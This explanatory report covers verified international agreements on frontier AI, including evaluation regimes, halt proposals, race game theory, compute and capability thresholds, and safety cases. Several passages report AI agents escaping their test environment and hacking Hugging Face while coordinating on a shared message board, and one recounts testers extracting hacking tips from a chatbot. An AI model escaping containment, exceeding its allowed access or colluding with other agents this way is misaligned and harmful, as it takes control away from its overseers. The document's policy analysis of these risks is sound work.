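# Verified International Agreements on Safe AI: Agreed Evaluations, Incentives and Enforcement

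## What an agreed evaluation regime for AI would do

Under an agreed evaluation regime, states accept common tests for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and permit only systems that pass. Each state applies the tests at home, and the states check one another's compliance. Civil aviation and merchant shipping already work in roughly this way.

No binding regime of this kind exists for AI as of December 2026. In September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 political leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution for standards and verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and makes no test mandatory, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

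### The basic terms

Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on many examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and these models are called "open-weight".

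Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) or in chip-hours. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running it, and much of the argument about international rules depends on this difference.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. These can differ. For example, a model might be able to plan a break-in to a computer network, normally refuse to do so, but comply when the user presents the request as fiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for assessments both before and after release. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how risky or useful a system will be in the world.

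A threshold is an agreed level of computing power, capability or risk at which a duty or a ban begins. Without one, it can be unclear when an agreement applies. For example, the US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it remains unclear which incidents would warrant using it, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) objected.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It considers more than test scores, so the developer of a model that scores badly on a hacking test may still argue that the product is safe for summarising medical notes, because of where it runs and what its safeguards block. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, cites the UK AI Security Institute's version, which uses explicit reasoning to connect precise safety claims to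 evidence.

### Standard, certification, verification, enforcement

Aviation separates standards, certification, verification and enforcement, which people often confuse. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the minimum safety standards. National aviation authorities, not ICAO, certify flight crews by issuing licences. ICAO verifies states' compliance by auditing their oversight systems and publishing the results. Enforcement comes from a state with a large market rather than from ICAO. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. The paper proposes a similar system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify states and leave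 firms to national regulators.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under "monitoring compliance". An agreement's drafters would be safer separating certification from verification. Certification is a finding about whatever the developer submitted, while verification also has to deal with systems that nobody submitted and with the chance that the version in use differs from the version that passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes much of verification as identifying which models, code and data a developer used, so that someone can run the desired tests on them.

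A sensible standard may be hard to verify. For example, states might agree to filter certain dangerous knowledge out of training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately easy to do but harder to verify, because inspectors might have to re-run part of the original computation.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, distinguishes enforcement from verification. Verification gives assurance about what has happened so far, while enforcement gives assurance about what will happen. Inspectors can find a state in breach of an agreement but have no means of stopping it.

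### Why national rules may fall short

Trager and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for each state to put tests, certificates and penalties into its own law. Their reasons are that harm and models cross borders, and that firms and states compete.

An online service reaches many countries, so an accident or misuse in one can harm people in another. Someone could use AI to help design a chemical or biological agent and then release it in another country. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The agents could have taken the same route across a national border.

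A model is also a file, so a thief can copy it exactly and carry it off on a consumer storage device. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so many more people can use a frontier model than could build one. A law that applies only where a model is trained therefore misses most of the places where it is used. Open-weight release has the same effect without theft. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* notes that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers do not apply to them.

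Competition also leads firms to spend less on safety, and a state that wants to favour its own firms may loosen its rules. Fortune (2026) reported the long-held belief that a pause in AI development would give China an advantage. Developers reason similarly about each other. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind expects effective protection for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

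The competition argument is probably the least certain of these, because it predicts how governments will behave, and they do not always behave as predicted. In the summer of 2026 the US government restrained its own leading companies. According to Fortune, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. So a state can act alone even in the middle of a race, though the US action covered American firms and followed few published rules.

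A better objection is that very few states build frontier models. In a country chart that Trager and colleagues reproduce, the US accounted for 16 of the 36 significant machine learning systems from 2022, the UK for eight and China for three. According to the Indian Express article, only the US and China now have genuine frontier capability. With only two hosts, two national laws might be enough. But each government would still want to know that the other was applying its law, so the objection is a better argument for a small agreement than for no agreement.

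It also weakens with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors can break an agreement and enforcement gets harder.

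An agreed evaluation regime does not require identical laws everywhere. Trager and colleagues argue only for common minimum standards on risks that all states share, especially threats to public safety, and expect states to keep differing on matters such as privacy.

### Passing, banning and reporting

States that decide to act together still have to choose what kind of rule to write.

Under a conformity rule, no AI system above the threshold may run unless it has passed the agreed evaluation. The developer carries the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against the system. China's aviation law applies this kind of rule to foreign flight crews, recognising their licences only if the requirements for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

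A prohibition bans named things and allows everything else, so anyone who objects to a system or use must show that the ban covers it. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* covers one appeal for such rules, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which calls for limits on what AI systems may do and on what people may do with them. A fixed cap on training compute is also a prohibition. A ban covers only the dangers somebody thought to name, and frontier models sometimes have abilities that surprise their developers. Tests partly share this weakness, since testers look for what they already fear, but a conformity rule can at least require the developer to argue the whole case for safety.

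Disclosure duties require a developer or a state to report certain facts, without restricting the activity itself. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one example. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies that sign it commit to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Of these duties, reporting is the easiest to accept, but it does not make the reports comparable. Anterola and colleagues compare what three leading developers have published on cyber thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depend on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold.

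The wording of a draft can make it unclear which kind of rule it contains. The leaders' call of September 2026 includes "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but doesn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly, so it is closer to a disclosure rule than to the conformity rule it sounds like. A conformity rule, in turn, works as a ban for as long as its standard requires proof that no developer can supply.

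### One model, from training run to foreign sale

In a hypothetical case, a company in Country A plans to train a model called Heron and hopes to sell it to hospitals in Country B. Both countries belong to an agreed evaluation regime with a conformity rule, but Country C does not.

Before training starts, the company knows roughly how much compute it will use but not what Heron will be able to do. A compute threshold can apply at this point, whereas a capability threshold has to wait until there is a model to test. The drafters must therefore decide which threshold triggers which duty, whether the company needs permission to begin or only has to give notice, and whether the rule covers a version for the army. Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. It would apply rules before and during training as well as at release, because it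 may be impossible to prevent all unauthorised use once a model exists. Training also requires more compute than any other stage, which keeps the number of possible builders small.

Training then takes some months. Country B wants to know that this is the run the company declared and that no larger, undeclared run is under way elsewhere. The member states have to agree on what inspectors may see and how they will look for hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten split the problem into preventing anyone from acquiring uncontrolled resources, detecting capacity outside the control regime, and preventing escape from inside it.

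The testers will need a written standard once Heron is finished, and the states should agree on it long before then. It should set out which dangers it covers, what level of risk is tolerable, and what evidence would show that a system is beneficial as well as safe. Someone also has to choose the testers and decide how much access they get. Some evaluations only require sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, but others require access to its internal workings, which a rival would want to steal. After the Hugging Face episode, the drafters would also want a rule on how securely the testers must seal off the test environment.

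Suppose Heron does well on the biology tests and badly on the cyber tests. The company adds safeguards and submits a safety case for one use, hospital administration, with the model running only on the company's own servers. The agreement has to specify who decides whether that is good enough. Country A's regulator knows the company best, but its government may want the sale. An international body would be less influenced by that interest, but it would know less about the company and would hold sensitive material from several states. The agreement also has to specify what follows a refusal: more training, an appeal, or an order to lock the weights away.

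A certificate also has to specify the form of release. Anterola and colleagues handle this with a simplifying assumption, a multiplier *s* for exposure:

expected harm under a given release = *s* × expected harm over a public online interface

For the public interface, *s* is 1. For restricted access it is lower, and for open weights it can be higher than 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Heron's expected harm over a public interface is 2 units a year and the agreed limit is 3. Heron would pass with restricted hospital access at *s* = 0.5, which gives 1 unit, but fail as an open-weight release at *s* = 4, which gives 8. Later updates to Heron, and products that other firms build on it, can change what it can do, so the states need a rule for when a change requires a new test.

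Now the company offers Heron to hospitals in Country B. B's government can accept A's certificate, repeat the tests itself, or accept the certificate only if an outside body has checked that A's regulator does its job. B also needs a law that keeps uncertified systems off its market. This is called conditional market access, which means allowing trade in AI products or inputs only with states or firms that meet the standard.

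Finally, a firm in Country C offers the same hospitals a cheaper model that nobody has tested, perhaps one built from a stolen copy of Heron's weights. Country C has not broken the agreement, because it never joined. The members can refuse the import, withhold advanced chips, or offer C something in return for joining. Under each option, someone in the member countries loses something, starting with the hospitals that wanted the lower price. The members have to decide who will bear these losses and what they will do if a member starts buying from C.

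## Choosing between a safety test, a halt and no agreement

The Heron example assumed that the member states had already agreed to test AI systems and allow the ones that pass. Many people who worry about AI would choose something else. Some want a halt on more capable systems until researchers understand how to make them safe. Others would let development continue until agreed warning signs appear. Still others would have the democracies lead a slowdown and talk to China along the way. The US president opposes any slowdown because the country might lose its lead over China.

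These positions rest largely on different estimates of how likely an uncontrolled race is to end in catastrophe, how much a state would gain by winning it, and how well anyone can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

### Testing or halting

A conformity rule sacrifices fewer benefits than a halt. Patients, scientists and businesses continue to get better AI, and developers have a reason to look for good evidence of safety because it earns them permission to sell. States that are behind can still catch up if their systems pass. Governments also have some practice at testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, cites the UK and US AI safety institutes' joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

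The same review contains the main argument against relying on tests. It quotes a 2024 statement by the UK institute that evaluations cannot yet give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Small changes to a test's wording can change the score. Until tests become more reliable, a strict conformity rule would in practice be a ban, and a lax one would approve systems on weak evidence.

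Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for an open halt instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, and are concerned about superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to align such a system (make it reliably pursue what people want), and that a regulator or an international standards body would know no better than the developers. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that governments accept only far smaller risks in other industries.

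They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, rather than test it afterwards, because large training runs are easier to control than everyone who might run a finished model.

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models from 2025, so the ban would cover training models well behind today's best, although people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

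A cap on compute alone doesn't work for long, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in a little over four years, and developers could reach the banned level without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

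The US and China would run the agreement through an executive council and could add other states to it. Scher and colleagues expect that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint halt might last decades. Ending it could require an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, and a consensus that the field's methods would work for superintelligence. So even a halt eventually needs a test, because somebody has to judge when that evidence is good enough to end the halt.

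The halt's supporters acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They also accept that the political will does not exist yet, and they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, which lets development continue under supervision but stops it if the evidence shows too much risk. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and the US and China would both have to join. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and evaluate each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable,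 the member states would have to make the developer pause.

This approach is attractive because governments that disagree about how dangerous superintelligence will be can still agree now on what they would do if they saw the danger. However, the recommendation is unclear about the hardest case, when the evidence is inconclusive. Its first sentence requires that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so the model would fail. The next requires a pause if they "determine" that it does pose such a risk, so the model could go ahead. With today's evaluations, the first wording would come close to the halt that Scher and colleagues want.

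### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

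Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He has since changed his mind about the pace of AI development, because AI has begun to help build its own successors and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

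Amodei's proposal for China combines an offer with pressure. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wants the democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". They would do this by withholding advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

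In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Under this plan, the US uses its lead over China to do safety work, so the lead has to last at least as long as the work takes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts that it will. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead is much shorter. The project would prefer that the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The US would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and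 then as slowly as it could without losing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The plan also asks China to cooperate with governments that are trying to hold it back. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", among other aims.

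Such suspicion weakens the third step, though a state that expects to fall further behind may also have more reason to bargain.

### The case for no agreement

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Donald Trump refuses to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that AI will drive economic growth, innovation and military affairs, and that America must win the race with China. If superintelligence could defeat any army and disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the state that came second would depend on the winner's goodwill. On this view, a treaty that the rival secretly breaks is worse than no treaty, and opponents of a treaty doubt that anyone could verify compliance.

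They can also point to China's behaviour. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence. Shortly afterwards the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop it, with over $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, as concluding that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

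Another argument does not depend on China. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that large firms can bear the cost of new rules more easily than new competitors can, and that foreign governments could use a joint regime to restrict what AI systems say. It also recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. The example is a fair warning about forecasts, but the Hugging Face attack has already happened, so it is a weaker reason to dismiss that attack.

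The institute's argument is mainly against the US stopping alone. It counts against a joint agreement only if China would refuse a deal or break it. The argument also assumes that winning is very valuable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

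*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this makes racing more dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten its own builder if it escaped control. And if the builder did keep control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over everyone else in their own country, which would threaten the democracy the race was meant to defend.

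### A two-state model of the race

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* combines these estimates in one formula. Two states have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. When one catches the other cheating, the agreement collapses and both race. The model uses four quantities:

- *U(C)* is the value to a state of both sides keeping the agreement, set at 1.
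- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control over AI or a war between the two.
- *P(W | D)* is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it broke the agreement first.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does catastrophe. A state then has no reason to break the agreement as long as

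*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W | D)* < 1

The same formula covers the decision to join if the state's chance of winning without an agreement replaces *P(W | D)*.

Suppose that signing an agreement is worth 1 to the leading state, that winning a race is worth 1.5, and that the leader would win with probability 0.8. If the race has a 20% chance of catastrophe, it is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96 to the leader, which should therefore sign. If the chance is 10%, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, and the leader should not sign. The two options are equal at a risk of one in six, or about 17%.

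Informed people's estimates of the risk differ enough to change which option looks best. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues assume 15% for a race, which makes a race worth 1.02. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, a range that includes the break-even point. These figures answer somewhat different questions, and the survey covered futures both with and without international coordination. Still, two leaders with the same goals could reasonably make opposite choices because they estimate the risk differently.

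The paper suggests that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still gain by joining. That is possible with some values, but with the paper's own example values of 1.5 for winning and 10% for catastrophe, a state gains only if its chance of winning is below 74%. A leader with an 80% chance would want a concession that raised the agreement's value to it from 1 to more than 1.08. The follower has good reason to offer one, because a race is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the follower and an agreement is worth 1. A leader with a 90% chance would want more than 1.21. The lead that Amodei wants to preserve would therefore give the democracies more bargaining power but also make them harder to satisfy.

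The model makes agreement look easier than it is, partly because it counts defeat as just as bad as extinction. The paper acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the leader values defeat at more than 0.25, racing is the better choice even with a 20% risk of catastrophe.

The other is that the risk is fixed. Amodei says the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. To take invented numbers, suppose a leader uses part of its lead to work on safety, which lowers its chance of winning from 80% to 75% and the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The race would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.01, slightly more than the agreement. Lifland's objection is in effect that a short lead isn't long enough to reduce the risk that much.

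### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and races only if it expects the other to race. People who think that agreement is hopeless often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

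The numbers above can produce either game. The table below applies the same model to two equally matched states, assuming that the first to break the agreement wins with probability 0.8 and that each has an even chance if both race from the start.

| Value to one state | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 | 1 |
| It breaks the agreement first | 1.08 | 0.96 |
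| Both race from the start | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| It keeps the agreement, the other breaks it | 0.27 | 0.24 |

At a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains by cheating even if its partner complies, but at 20% it is a trust dilemma. So people who disagree about which dilemma states face are largely disagreeing about how dangerous AI is and how much states would gain by winning.

Even in a trust dilemma, a state may need to be very sure that the other side will hold back before it does so itself. Katzke and Futerman say that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation", because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than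 one in nine. With the payoffs in the 20% column above, it would have to be more than 90% sure, because it gains little by keeping the agreement if the other side does too (1 against 0.96) and loses much more if the other side cheats (0.24 against 0.60).

Faster detection would help a great deal. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to cut the first mover's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, the required confidence would fall from 90% to 30%. At a 10% risk, the value of breaking the agreement first would fall from 1.08 to 0.81, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Verification can therefore make an agreement workable even if the states never agree about the danger.

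Roussel and colleagues use a richer model, in which one state is ahead and a catastrophe can be worse than losing. The model has four possible patterns. Both states pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In between, they may face a trust dilemma or "subversion", in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in this last pattern. In the model, the follower stops sprinting once it fears catastrophe enough, whereas Amodei's plan relies heavily on cutting off the follower's chip supply. Roussel and colleagues also find that agreement gets easier as the winner's advantage shrinks, so describing AI as a contest that decides everything makes a deal harder.

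### Whether a shared test could change minds

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how beliefs can push a cautious state into racing. The US thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own. It goes ahead because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. Tests could reverse the decision by showing that the US's risk of losing control is above 20%, and inspections could do so by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

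A shared test could also correct a state's view of its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra motive to race. If it leads, it pays an investment *I* and gets a prize *V* with probability *π*(self), its own chance of building a safe system. If it fails, it suffers damage *D*. If it follows, it gets no prize and suffers *D* whenever the rival fails. The advantage of leading is then

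*π*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival))

The last term is the extra motive. For example, if the damage is 10 and a state gives itself a 90% chance of success and its rival 70%, the term adds 2. If both sides ran the same tests on each other's systems and found them about equally safe, the term would shrink towards zero. A conformity rule could also shrink it directly by making the weaker developer improve. But the tests might instead confirm that one side is more careful, which would strengthen that side's reason to race.

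There is little evidence that tests can change governments' positions. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But these are the views of scientists and the public, not of the people who would sign a treaty. The Hugging Face attack may be better evidence. It helped to change Amodei's mind, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within 48 hours. However, according to The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours.

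Test results can also make an agreement less stable. If a leader took a run of good results as proof that the danger of a race was 10% rather than 20%, the value of racing would rise from 0.96 to 1.08. Good results for today's models are weak evidence about the danger of a hurried race to build much stronger ones, so the states should agree beforehand on what a pass means.

States can start gathering this evidence before they choose between a test and a halt. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

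A safety test or a halt has to be worth more to the states than a race. The model assumes that an agreement removes all risk of catastrophe, but a conformity rule will sometimes pass a system that it should have stopped. In the 20% example, the leader gains only 0.04 by signing instead of racing. If systems that passed the test still carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the agreement would be worth 0.95 to the leader, less than the 0.96 it would expect from racing. The leader would also prefer racing to a halt if the halt gave up benefits worth more than 0.04 to it.

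## Writing the standard for safe and beneficial AI

The drafters of a standard have to decide which systems it covers, what developers must show about those systems and at what stage of development, and whether to require benefits as well as safety.

### Which systems the rule covers

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and an inspector can check the estimate from the number of chips and how long they will run. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

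But a fixed threshold has the same weakness as the proposed cap on compute, and covers less each year as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will drop below a threshold *T* after

*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln(*g*) years

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after about 2.1 years developers could build the model without crossing the threshold. The drafters could cut the threshold by two thirds every year to keep up. But after four years it would be about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the rule would cover many small firms and universities.

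A compute trigger can also miss models that get their abilities from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The rule could also count the compute used to train the stronger model, but only if inspectors can find out where the training data came from.

A capability trigger depends on the danger itself, so it doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. Chinese and Western scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing an agreed red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing.

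But a capability trigger can only apply once there is a model to test, and the model can become more capable after the test without any new training if users give it better tools or run many copies together. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack shared a message board and together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A test of one copy would have underestimated what the agents could do together.

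The third possible trigger is intended use. China's binding rules mostly work this way. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that most duties depend on whether a firm offers generative AI to people in mainland China. An intended-use trigger suits a product with one purpose and one provider better than it suits general-purpose models, because people keep finding new uses for these models as they improve. Zhao adds that simply releasing open weights may not clearly count as providing a service.

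The three triggers can work together. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. An international rule could use compute to decide who must give notice before training, capability to decide who must prove that a system is safe, and use to decide what the proof must cover. A standing body would have to keep the compute threshold up to date.

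### What the developer must show

The simplest safety argument is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If skilled testers cannot get useful help with a bioweapon from a model, whether its safeguards work doesn't matter for that risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as one way to argue that a system cannot cause catastrophic harm.

As leading models improve, fewer of them can pass such a test. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. If the standard prohibited dangerous cyber abilities, a model like Mythos could never pass, however well its developer guarded it. Defenders would also be unable to use it to find and fix the same flaws.

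A standard can instead let a capable model pass if it has adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and verifying users' identities. But "adequate" is hard to define. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its experts needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If adequate safeguards had to be unbreakable, none of these models would pass. A more usable standard would specify how long safeguards must hold against attackers of a given skill. For example, OpenAI's chatbot would meet a four-hour requirement against attackers as skilled as the Institute's experts, but not a hundred-hour one.

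Safeguards against misuse by users also do little about a model that causes harm on its own. A safety case can cover both problems, because the developer has to argue that the whole arrangement is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes this method partly because earlier legal wording was vague. One California bill, for example, asked developers for a "positive safety determination" without specifying what evidence would support it.

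The developer starts by describing the system and where it will run, and lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable. It then works out how each outcome could happen and gives evidence that it is unlikely. *Safety Cases* groups the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it from doing so.
- It is able to cause one but can be trusted not to.
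- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe, which may become necessary when people can no longer judge for themselves.

A case for Heron, the hypothetical hospital model, could combine several of these. The company might show that Heron cannot help with biological weapons. For cyberattacks, where Heron did badly on the tests, it might argue that the model runs only on the company's servers, with no outside connection.

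IDAIS would require a "high-confidence" case with a quantitative analysis convincing to the scientific community. The case would also cover the developer's own incentives and lines of accountability. Independent experts might have to approve it before further training or release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if the case's assumptions stopped holding. Heron, for example, would shut down if somebody connected it to the internet.

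The developer writes the safety case and wants it to pass, so a safety case depends on its reviewers to notice any dangers the developer left out. The method is also unfinished. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

### Quantitative guarantees

The most demanding option is a mathematical guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of such methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each method has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, or that it fails to do so with no more than a stated probability:

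*P*(the AI's action breaks the specification, according to the world model) ≤ *ε*

Suppose an AI sets the dose of an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, allowing for a range of differences between patients. The specification is that blood sugar must stay above a certain level. The AI proposes a dose together with a proof that the chance of breaking the specification is at most one in a million. The pump delivers the dose only if the verifier accepts the proof, so nobody has to understand or trust the AI.

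This would be very useful in an agreement between rivals, because each state could run the verifier itself instead of trusting the other's experts. The states would still have to agree on the world model and the specification.

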